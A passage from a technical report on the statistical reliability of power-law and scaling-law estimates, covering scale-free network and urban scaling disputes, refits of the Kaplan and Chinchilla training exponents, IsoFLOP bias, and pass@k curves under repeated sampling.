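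The two-decade rule is hard to apply to AI. With OpenAI's 2020 exponent of 0.05, cutting the loss by two decades (a factor of 100) would take 40 decades (a factor of 10^40) more compute, so no experiment could satisfy the rule on the vertical axis. A small vertical range is acceptable if the scatter is much smaller, as it often is for training loss, but it is a serious weakness in noisy data, as the work on cities shows.

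### The dispute over scale-free networks

The longest argument about power laws concerns networks, which consist of nodes (such as people or web pages) and the links between them. A node's degree is its number of links. In 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that degrees followed a power law in three very different networks. They proposed that this happens because new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, a mechanism they called preferential attachment. Networks with power-law degrees became known as scale-free, and many researchers came to see them as nearly universal.

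Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the claim on 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Some data sets have more than one set of degrees because they contain directed links or several kinds of link, so they split each data set into simple graphs. They discarded graphs too sparse or too dense to be scale-free and applied the Clauset procedure to the remaining 3,662. Because other researchers had used "scale-free" in different ways, they defined several levels of evidence. The levels overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

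| Category | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half of the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test in at least half of the graphs | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half of the graphs | 10% |
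| Strongest | Meets the Strong conditions in 90% of graphs and Super-Weak in 95% | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The lognormal fit better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in 40%. Broido and Clauset correctly report that the lognormal fits as well or better in 88%, but by the same count the power law fits as well or better in 52%. The procedure favoured the power law in some ways, because it chose the part of each tail that the power law fit best and compared the alternatives only on that part.

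The results also depend on which networks are in the collection. Fungal and slime-mould networks made up 28% of it, and all of them were classified as Not Scale Free. Without them, that category would shrink from 49% to about 29% of the remaining data sets, while the Strongest category would grow only from 4% to 5%. When Broido and Clauset relaxed the rules so that a single qualifying graph was enough, 18% of data sets reached the Strongest category. The finding that strong evidence is uncommon is therefore much more robust than the 49% figure.

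*Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks* later applied the same criteria and found that only 6% of its graphs passed the goodness-of-fit test. About 98% of the graphs had at least 50 nodes in the tail, so very small tails don't explain the failures.

In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) responded to an early version of the study by rejecting its definition. They argue that real data never follow a pure power law, and that even the standard model of preferential attachment doesn't produce one. They use a broader class of distributions from statistics, in which the share of nodes with degree above k is ℓ(k)·k^−a. The factor ℓ(k) can be any slowly varying function, such as log k. Slowly varying means that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 as k grows, for any fixed t > 0.

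They then applied three estimators that converge on the true exponent for any distribution in this class, given enough independent data. They called a network power-law if all three estimates of its degree distribution's exponent were below 5, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Among 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes, 49% of the undirected ones qualified. Of the directed ones, 24% qualified for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% for at least one. They concluded that scale-free networks are not rare.

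Voitalov and colleagues state that no test can determine whether a finite data set comes from a distribution that meets the broader definition. Such a distribution can take any shape up to some enormous degree and become a power law only beyond that. A distribution that doesn't meet the definition can also look like a perfect power law in any sample that anyone could collect. Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in general how quickly the estimates converge.

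Convergence can be slow even in a simple case. If ℓ(k) is the natural logarithm of k and the true exponent a is 1.5, the local slope on a log-log plot is 1.28 at k = 100, 1.39 at k = 10,000, and still only 1.43 at k = 1,000,000. Even with excellent data, a researcher would underestimate the exponent over this range, although the power law is correct in the limit.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks the two sides of the debate over scale-free networks are discussing different things. One side treats scale-freeness as a property of an ideal network that grows forever by the same mechanism, so a network that fails a test now might pass after growing. The other treats it as a property of the finite networks people have measured. Holme suggests keeping both ideas but giving them different names, since some mathematical results hold only for infinite networks. For example, a disease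 can spread widely through an infinite scale-free network with an exponent below 3, however low its infection rate, but this isn't strictly true of any real network.

That is a sensible way to settle the terminology, but forecasters need a law that holds at finite sizes. An exponent that is correct only in the limit may be wrong at 10,000 times today's compute. If a defender of a power law can explain every deviation as an effect that disappears at larger sizes, the law no longer predicts anything at the sizes people care about.

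### From tails to curves

Exponents for training, inference and research input relate two variables, so some of these criticisms don't apply to them. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, points out that least squares on logarithms is unreliable for distributions but converges on the right slope in a regression, even if the noise isn't Gaussian. The standard errors may still be wrong. A regression also doesn't need a thousand values, because a well-controlled experiment can measure a slope with ten. Pass@k is an exception because it can depend on the tail of a distribution, namely how many extremely hard questions a test contains.

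An analyst who drops the smallest training runs from a regression because they don't lie on the line is in effect choosing a cutoff, the point where the power law begins. Fitting curves also requires comparing rival formulas and simulating data from them, as research on cities shows.

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues claimed that many properties of a city are power laws in its population. In their account, economic output, patents and crime have exponents above 1, so they grow faster than population, while resource use has an exponent below 1. Shalizi reanalysed economic output in 366 American metropolitan areas and confirmed the published exponent of 1.12, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 1.15 and an R-squared of 0.96. At that exponent, doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 9%.

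But most of that fit arises because a city with ten times as many people will have roughly ten times the output. R-squared would have been 0.94 even if output per person had no connection with population. When Shalizi divided output by population, which leaves the power law mathematically equivalent, R-squared fell to 0.24. The power law predicted a city's output per person from its population to within about 26%, compared with 30% for assuming it is the same in every city. Any plot of one growing total against another, such as cumulative research output against cumulative research input, may look convincing for the same reason.

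The data also did not distinguish the power law from other formulas. A logarithmic curve and a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, predicted output per person about as well. Shalizi then simulated cities whose output followed the logistic curve and fitted power laws to them. The median exponent was 1.12, 95% of the estimates fell between 1.10 and 1.15, and the median R-squared was 0.96, the same figures as for the real cities. A researcher would therefore find a precise exponent and a high R-squared even if the power law were wrong and output per person eventually stopped growing.

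The exponent may not measure the effect of city size either. Large cities have more specialised industries, such as finance and professional services. When Shalizi added the shares of four such industries to the regression, using the 133 cities with complete data, the exponent for output per person fell from 0.12 to about zero, with a standard error of 0.03. An exponent can describe a correlation accurately but poorly predict what would happen if someone changed only the input.

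### Boundaries and noise

Cities also have no natural boundaries, so Arcaute and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, built thousands of alternative maps of the cities of England and Wales. They varied the population density and level of commuting a place needed to count as part of a city. Most indicators grew in proportion to population on every map, contrary to the claimed laws. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) notes that incomes do grow faster than population in American cities, so England and Wales may be unusual. In that case, the error would be to assume that one exponent holds everywhere.

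For some quantities, the choice of city boundary alone can change whether the quantity appears to grow faster or slower than population. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which the exponent for carbon dioxide emissions crossed 1 when researchers switched between city boundaries and metropolitan areas. Analysts estimating exponents for AI must make a similar choice about which staff, experiments and computers count as research input, which also has no natural boundary.

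Leitão and colleagues also showed that the estimated exponent can depend on assumptions about noise. They fitted five models to 15 data sets. In each model the average is a power law in population, but the scatter around it is described differently. Least squares on logarithms assumes the same relative scatter in small and large cities, so every city counts equally. If the variance is instead proportional to the average, relative scatter is smaller in larger cities, and the largest cities have much more influence on the slope. A third approach assigns each patent, dollar or case to an individual person, with a probability that depends on the size of that person's city. The table shows the exponents from these three models for some of the data sets.

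| Data set | Least squares on logarithms | Variance proportional to average | Assigned to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic output | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| US roads | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| European cinema attendance | 1.46 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| European theatres | 0.91 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| Brazilian AIDS cases | 0.74 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The American exponents hardly change, but the exponent for AIDS cases in Brazil moves from well below 1 to above it. For each of the three models, a formal comparison with an exponent of exactly 1 gave strong evidence that the relation was nonlinear, but the exponent was below 1 under some models and above 1 under others. Across all 15 data sets and five models, only 5 of the 75 combinations passed a test of whether the model could have produced the data.

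A stable exponent alone does not establish a power law. The exponent for American output is nearly the same under every noise model, but Shalizi could not tell whether the output follows a power law or a curve that levels off.

Least squares on logarithms also can't include zeros, because zero has no logarithm. Leitão and colleagues point out that analysts have to remove cities with no patents, although zero is a valid count. Anyone who plots success rates on a logarithmic axis has the same problem with tasks that a model never solved. Removing those tasks makes weak models look better than they are, which flattens the slope.

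### Two thirds or three quarters

The relation between an organism's mass and its metabolic rate, the rate at which it uses energy, is probably the best-supported power law in biology. It covers organisms from bacteria to whales and has a proposed mechanism, so it meets both of the critics' criteria. Even so, biologists have long disagreed about whether the exponent is 2/3 or 3/4.

The theory behind 2/3 is that an animal loses heat through its surface, and surface area grows as mass to the power 2/3 if large and small animals have the same shape. The rival theory, which West helped to develop, derives 3/4 from the branching networks that carry supplies to cells. *The Rules of Growth* (2017), Advisor Perspectives' review of West's book, uses the example of elephants, which are roughly 10,000 times heavier than rats. An exponent of 3/4 implies that an elephant uses 1,000 times as much energy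 as a rat, while 2/3 implies about 460 times. Even with this 10,000-fold difference in mass, the two predictions differ by only a factor of 2.2, and energy use can differ considerably between species of the same size.

Even a large sample may not distinguish between the two exponents if many of its species are closely related. Suppose a biologist measures 100 species spread evenly over four decades of mass, with a scatter of 0.2 in log₁₀, so that a typical species is off the line by a factor of 1.6. If the species were independent, the 95% interval for the exponent would be about ±0.03, narrow enough to exclude at least one of the two values. But close relatives share much of their biology and tend to deviate from the line in the same direction. If the 100 species belonged to ten groups whose members all deviated together, they would provide only as much information as ten species. The interval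 would widen to about ±0.11, and an estimate halfway between the two exponents would be compatible with both. AI models can be related in a similar way, since many share training data, methods or a common base model, so a plot of 100 models may contain far fewer than 100 independent points.

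## Refits of published training exponents

Training exponents are the easiest in AI to estimate because researchers choose the inputs, count their own compute and can do hundreds of small runs with little noise. Even so, the two best-known estimates disagreed widely, and one published confidence interval was about fifty times too narrow.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this formula for the loss of a language model:

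L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest achievable loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited training. A and B set the size of those two terms, while the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

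Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model gets fewer tokens on a fixed budget. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 1 − a. If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and tokens should grow at the same rate.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

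In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most new compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. If the best model size grows as compute to the power a, this puts a at about 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and estimated a in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model about 830 times larger, while 0.50 makes it 100 times larger.

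DeepMind then tested its recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, which showed that DeepMind's recommendation was better but didn't explain why the estimates differed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of the run's length.

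In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this with over 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88 fairly closely, then changed the method step by step. The table gives their results on one of two data sets.

| Method | Exponent a | 95% interval | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.998 |
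| Also counts the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.998 |
| Also shortens the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.994 |
| Also matches the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.999 |
| Tunes the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.49 to 0.54 | 0.998 |

Hoffmann's explanation accounts for only a small part of the gap. The largest change came from counting the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Kaplan's warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, was also so long that small models needed extra tokens to get through it.

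Every line in the table fits almost perfectly, and no interval extends more than about 0.04 from its estimate, but changing the method moved the exponent by 0.35. Most of the corrections helped small models much more than large ones. Tuning small systems badly will probably skew the exponent in a similar way in any study.

The effect of a parameter-counting error on the fitted exponents depends on the kind of error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published sizes of Hoffmann's models differ from a standard calculation by up to 15%. Switching between the two barely changed the exponents, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately altered the sizes, multiplying them all by the same moderate factor did not change α, but adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters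 gave values from 0.20 to 0.48. That test was extreme, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters, but real choices can have similar effects. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Pearce and Song in which including the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, raised α from 0.135 to 0.366.

### The 2024 replication

Hoffmann's third method, which fitted the full formula to all the final losses, gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. This did not overlap with the first method's interval of 0.488 to 0.502.

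In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI wanted to repeat the fit, but DeepMind had not published the data. They recovered 245 runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper by converting it into a format that stores the position and colour of every point. The positions gave each model's size and training compute. The colours gave the loss, but only to within about 0.01, because the colour scale had 256 shades.

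For the main fit, Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The new estimate of the exponent a was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 runs.

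The cause was a fault in the fitting software's settings, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The program minimised the average error across runs instead of the total. The average was so small that it met the program's stopping criterion before the fit had converged. Every bootstrap refit also stopped early, so the refits hardly moved from their starting point and gave almost identical estimates, which made the interval too narrow.

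The early stop also distorted the estimates. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The refit made the third method's results consistent with those of the other two. The Chinchilla paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent recovery of data from another chart in that paper, which gave an estimate of about 0.50 for the exponent *a*, with an interval 0.045 wide.

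The correct interval still leaves out some of the uncertainty. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted 217 of the recovered runs with different measures of error, including squared error and the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight. The table compares these fits with the earlier ones. The last column is calculated from the exponents, because at the best model size the loss above E falls as compute to the power αβ/(α + β).

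| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | E | α | β | a | Compute needed to halve the loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 | 88 times |
| 2024 refit, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 | 49 times |
| 2024 refit, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.57 | 35 times |
| 2026 refit, squared error | 1.91 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.57 | 33 times |
| 2026 refit, Huber loss | 1.83 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.56 | 46 times |

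(For all 245 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues print a as 0.512, but their α and β imply 0.57.)

Including five of the 245 runs therefore raises β by about a quarter and, at Chinchilla's budget, lowers the best ratio from about 18 tokens per parameter to about 6. Dropping them is reasonable, because nobody would train a large model on so little data and the formula fits them badly, but it is a judgement about where the formula applies. The last column overstates the disagreement a little, since the loss in each fit is measured from that fit's own floor.

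### Choices that papers often leave out

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released scores or trained models. Among papers that stated how many data points they used, the number ranged from four to several hundred, but most used fewer than 50. In most of these papers, a fault like the one in the Chinchilla fit would be hard to detect.

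Li and colleagues then varied the choices, using the recovered Chinchilla runs, Porian's runs and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The starting point affected the result because fitting software improves an initial guess step by step and can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. On the Chinchilla runs, a search that started from Hoffmann's published parameters ended close to them, though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replication that starts from the original answer may therefore reproduce it even when a better fit exists. On the team's own models, the 4,500-point search gave the scaling law furthest from Hoffmann's.

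Changing the measure of error made less difference, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely. Many of the optimizers, the programs that carry out the search, reached similar solutions, and the exceptions followed no obvious pattern.

The choice of training runs could determine the estimated optimal number of tokens per parameter. When Li and colleagues fitted the law only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated optimum at large compute budgets was below 18, and it was above 22 when they used only runs with at least 22. Removing the largest models or using one learning rate for every model size also shifted the estimate a lot.

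### Bias in the IsoFLOP method

Hoffmann's second method, IsoFLOP, is among the most widely used because it avoids fitting the full formula. Researchers train models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets. For each budget, they fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size and take its lowest point as the best size. The exponent a is the slope of a line fitted to those best sizes against compute on log-log axes.

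Czech and colleagues applied the method to noise-free data from known formulas and still got wrong answers. If α and β differ, the true curve is steeper on one side, so the fitted parabola's lowest point is slightly off. The error grows with the range of sizes tested. With Hoffmann's exponents, it is 0.3% if the sizes run from half to twice the best one, and 4.1% if they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times. The error is the same at every budget, so it shifts the line without changing its slope.

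Researchers also must guess the best size before choosing which sizes to test. If their guesses are always wrong by the same factor, the slope is again correct, although narrow ranges now do worse than wide ones. If the guesses drift further off as compute grows, the exponent is wrong. Czech and colleagues saw signs of drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models. In their simulations, asymmetry and drift together caused errors of up to 35% in the recommended number of tokens at 1,000 times the largest tested budget.

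On the real Llama 3 runs, the IsoFLOP method recommended about 60% more tokens than a fit of the full formula. Czech and colleagues estimated the waste at 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The drift they simulated would waste only 0.2% of the budget, so the real experiment must have had larger problems. Removing badly centred runs, and compute budgets whose curves were too flat to show a minimum, nearly eliminated the gap.

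Their alternative fits the full formula more reliably. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds the best values of those three directly, and the program has to search over only two numbers instead of five. A program is likely to stop too soon when the condition number is high. This number compares the directions in which the fitting error changes fastest and slowest, and in one example it fell from 350 billion to 11.

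Czech and colleagues compared the methods on 9,216 noisy data sets, some with as few as eight runs. The worst error in a was 34% for the new method, 44% for Hoffmann's full-formula method and 716% for IsoFLOP. The two full-formula methods were about equally accurate in typical cases, so the new method's main benefit is protection against rare failures. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that its shortcut doesn't work with the usual measure of error, which compares logarithms of the loss and in their experience extrapolates better.

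### Nearly equal fits

Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrote the formula so that raising any parameter raises the predicted loss at every data point. Two opposite corners of a box of parameter values then give its lowest and highest predictions, so their search can rule out whole boxes at once. A better search cannot help, however, if different parameter values fit the data almost equally well.

Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic example, with its 75-fold gap in required compute, used ten points with 2% noise. At 300 times the tested range, the fits that came within 1% of the best fit predicted losses from 0.12 to 0.24. They designed the data to be ambiguous, so the example shows that such disagreement is possible but not how common it is.

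The four published data sets are better evidence, with gaps of 14- to 146-fold despite containing 81, 123, 133 and 149 runs. Certifying the full range for a five-parameter formula took too much computation, so it is unclear how far better optimisation would narrow those gaps. Delphi, the source of the 81-run set, also tested its extrapolation by training seven larger models, using up to about 300 times the compute of the fitted runs. Such a test can rule out many of the rival curves, but it requires training models at the scale the law was supposed to predict.

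### What hundreds of runs secure

The estimates of a from Hoffmann's three methods, the refits and Porian's corrected experiment all lie between 0.46 and 0.57. Kaplan's 0.73 is well outside that range, for known reasons. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, exponents in that range imply that the best model becomes 70 to 190 times larger. Researchers could get estimates precise enough to be useful because they could train models both larger and smaller than the best size and see where the loss was lowest.

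Researchers can't observe the loss floor directly, so the exponents that depend on it are less certain than a. Estimates of β from the same Chinchilla runs range from 0.28 to 0.46, which means that halving the loss above the floor could take anywhere from 33 to 88 times as much compute. Forecasts of capability depend more on these numbers than on a.

Exponents estimated from far fewer runs should be much less certain. If 240 runs give a standard error of 0.018, ten runs of the same quality over the same range would give about 0.09. Fitting five parameters to ten runs would leave five degrees of freedom and a t multiplier of 2.57, so the 95% interval would be about ±0.23. That interval around an estimate of 0.50 would reach Kaplan's 0.73.

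Errors in the method would add to that. Porian and colleagues found the causes of a 0.35 error by retraining models with one thing changed at a time. A team with ten runs and a single recipe could make the same error, get an R-squared above 0.99 and be unable to detect the problem from its data.

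## Experiments with repeated sampling

Repeated sampling is the easiest use of inference compute to study. Researchers ask a model the same question thousands of times, and because the attempts are independent, they can use one large set to estimate the results for any smaller number of attempts. The resulting curves are smooth and cover up to four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. Their exponents are less reliable than the smoothness suggests, because the results at the largest numbers of attempts depend on a few very hard questions.

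If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on one attempt, it fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k for that question is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k for a benchmark is the average over its questions. Nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains a correct answer:

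pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The formula with C(n, k) needs at least k attempts per question, so estimating pass@k from fewer attempts requires extrapolation.

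Best-of-k selection is stricter than pass@k because the system can submit only one answer. A verifier, such as a set of software tests or a model trained to judge answers, scores all k attempts, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. Best-of-k accuracy equals pass@k if the verifier is perfect and is usually lower if it isn't.

### The power law of 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per question on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on a fifth set of real software bugs. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of a sample of problems from the MATH benchmark with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000.

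On most of the tasks, −log(pass@k) roughly followed a power law, a·k^−b, where k is the number of attempts. When few questions remain unsolved, −log(pass@k) nearly equals the unsolved share, so b describes how quickly that share shrinks as k grows. The fit was less exact than in scaling laws for training, and some models clearly deviated from the power law on a set of formal proofs.

Selecting the right answer was much harder than producing it. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority voting and by two methods based on a reward model, and the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

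### Why the average follows a power law

The power law is puzzling because the failure rate on a single question doesn't follow one. If each attempt has a 0.1 probability of success, the failure rate is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. This decline is exponential, far faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. They also showed that the average of many exponential declines can be a power law if enough questions are extremely hard.

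Suppose that near zero the density of p across questions is C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k times this density. For large k only questions with small p still matter, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

average failure rate ≈ C·k^−b · ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^−b

where Γ, the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. Put less formally, after k attempts the model has solved nearly every question with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore close to the share of questions with p below 1/k, and that share shrinks as k^−b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

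The exponent therefore describes how many of a benchmark's questions are very hard for a given model. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1. A smaller b means more questions are almost impossible. If no question has p below some minimum, the average eventually falls exponentially instead of following a power law. Adding or removing hard questions changes the exponent even when the model stays the same.

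Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why benchmarks have the required distribution: designers try to include a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to notice and publish a power law than a messier curve. The second tendency would make power laws look more common than they are.

### An example with 100 questions

Let p follow a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, whose density is 0.3·p^−0.7. Then b is 0.3, and the failure rate approaches 0.90·k^−0.3. The table gives the exact values for an average test of 100 questions. Its last column gives the absolute slope of −log(pass@k) on log-log axes between k and 10k attempts.

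| Attempts k | Questions unsolved | −log(pass@k) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 1.47 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 44.1 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The local exponent settles only after the number of attempts has grown by several factors of ten, even though the distribution is idealized and the numbers contain no noise. A straight line fitted to the first three rows has an exponent of 0.38 and implies that the model would need about 480,000 attempts to solve 99% of the questions. The true number is about 3.2 million.

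The far end of the curve also depends on very few questions. On average, only about six of the 100 have p below 1 in 10,000, and they account for 92% of the failures that remain after 10,000 attempts. Another test drawn from the same distribution could easily contain 2 or 11 such questions instead.

The number of hard questions limits the precision of the exponent, however many attempts the researchers make. Suppose they knew p exactly for every question and estimated b from the 25 or so with p below 1%, using the standard maximum-likelihood method for heavy tails. The standard error would be 0.3/√25, or 0.06, and the 95% interval would run from 0.18 to 0.42. Halving the remaining failures takes about 5 times as many attempts if b is 0.42, and 47 times as many if it is 0.18.

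Marking errors distort the curve most in this tail. Brown and colleagues found that one of their 128 primary-school mathematics problems had a wrong answer in the key, and it was the only one that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never "solved" in 10,000 attempts. One such question keeps the measured failure rate from falling below 0.8%, which would bend the end of the curve. Marking wrong answers as correct makes a curve look too good. If a faulty software test accepts a wrong program once in 1,000 attempts, a model that can't solve the problem has a 63% chance of being credited with it after 1,000 attempts. In the set of software bugs, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program.

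### Exponents for models of different sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the power law to seven Pythia models on the same 128 MATH problems.

| Parameters | Exponent b |
|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 |
| 160 million | 0.280 |
| 410 million | 0.286 |
| 1 billion | 0.315 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 |
| 12 billion | 0.370 |

With an exponent of 0.370, ten times as many attempts cut −log(pass@k) by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.6 at 0.194. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that larger models get better returns on extra attempts, because the fits cover the same range of attempts for models at very different stages. According to the fitted curves, the smallest model had solved about 26% of the problems after 10,000 attempts, while the largest had solved about 87%. At 26%, −log(pass@k) is still far from the failure rate, so the theorem about large k doesn't yet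 apply.

A shift along the curve can produce this pattern by itself. In the Beta(0.3, 1) example, if every p is 10,000 times smaller for a weaker model, the true exponent is still 0.3 for both models. But a straight line fitted on log-log axes from 1 to 10,000 attempts gives 0.35 for the stronger model and 0.19 for the weaker one. Brown and colleagues noticed something similar in the real data, where the pass@k curves for models from one family looked like the same S-curve moved sideways. The Pythia exponents may therefore depend as much on how far along the curve each model had got as on the hard questions it had left.

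### Predicting the curve from fewer attempts

Making ten thousand attempts per question is practical for small models and short problems, but not for an agent that works for hours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict performance over a large number of attempts from small samples.

The usual method calculates pass@k for each k up to the number of attempts made and fits a least-squares line on log-log axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fit is unreliable. The points on the curve are not independent, because the whole estimated curve for any one question is calculated from a single count of correct answers. The points also differ in precision. For a question with a 1% chance of success per attempt and 100 attempts, the standard error is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for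 pass@100. Finally, a line fitted at small k may follow a component of the curve that becomes irrelevant at larger k, as with other sums of power laws. In the paper's tests, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

Distributional estimators assume a family of distributions for p across questions, fit it to the number of correct answers on each question, and calculate pass@k from the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the observed success rates into bins, with one bin for questions that the model had never solved. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimator had about a tenth of the relative error of least squares, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same error. When they used all 10,000 attempts per question from the real Pythia data, the two methods closely agreed. The distributional estimator's advantage is therefore that it needs less compute,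 because it assumes the shape of the distribution.

Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning assigned too many questions a p near zero, so its predictions of pass@k were too low at large k. They replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which gives the probability of the observed counts if p follows a beta distribution. In this model, a question with no correct answers in 50 attempts is evidence that p is low, not that it is zero. They also gave each new attempt to the question with the fewest successes so far, because easy questions provide almost no information about pass@k at large k.

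The tests used stored results from MATH and from Code Contests, a set of competitive programming problems. With 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per question, the new method came closest to the true curve. On the real data, the team couldn't isolate the effect of the extra attempts on hard questions.

The number of attempts limits how precisely any estimator can measure a small success rate. If a model fails a question 10,000 times, the 95% upper limit on its success rate p is about 3 in 10,000, but p could also be one in a million, or zero. Over a million attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the question at the first rate, would have a 63% chance of solving it at the second, and would never solve it at the third. The 10,000 failures are consistent with all three rates, so the prediction depends on the assumed distribution. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that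 they could not check success rates below 1 in 10,000, and that the fitted beta distribution may give the wrong curve even with unlimited attempts.

### Borrowing information from other models

Another way to save attempts is to use what earlier models have shown about the questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrow a method from the design of school and university examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty z, and the chance of a correct answer on one attempt is

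p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

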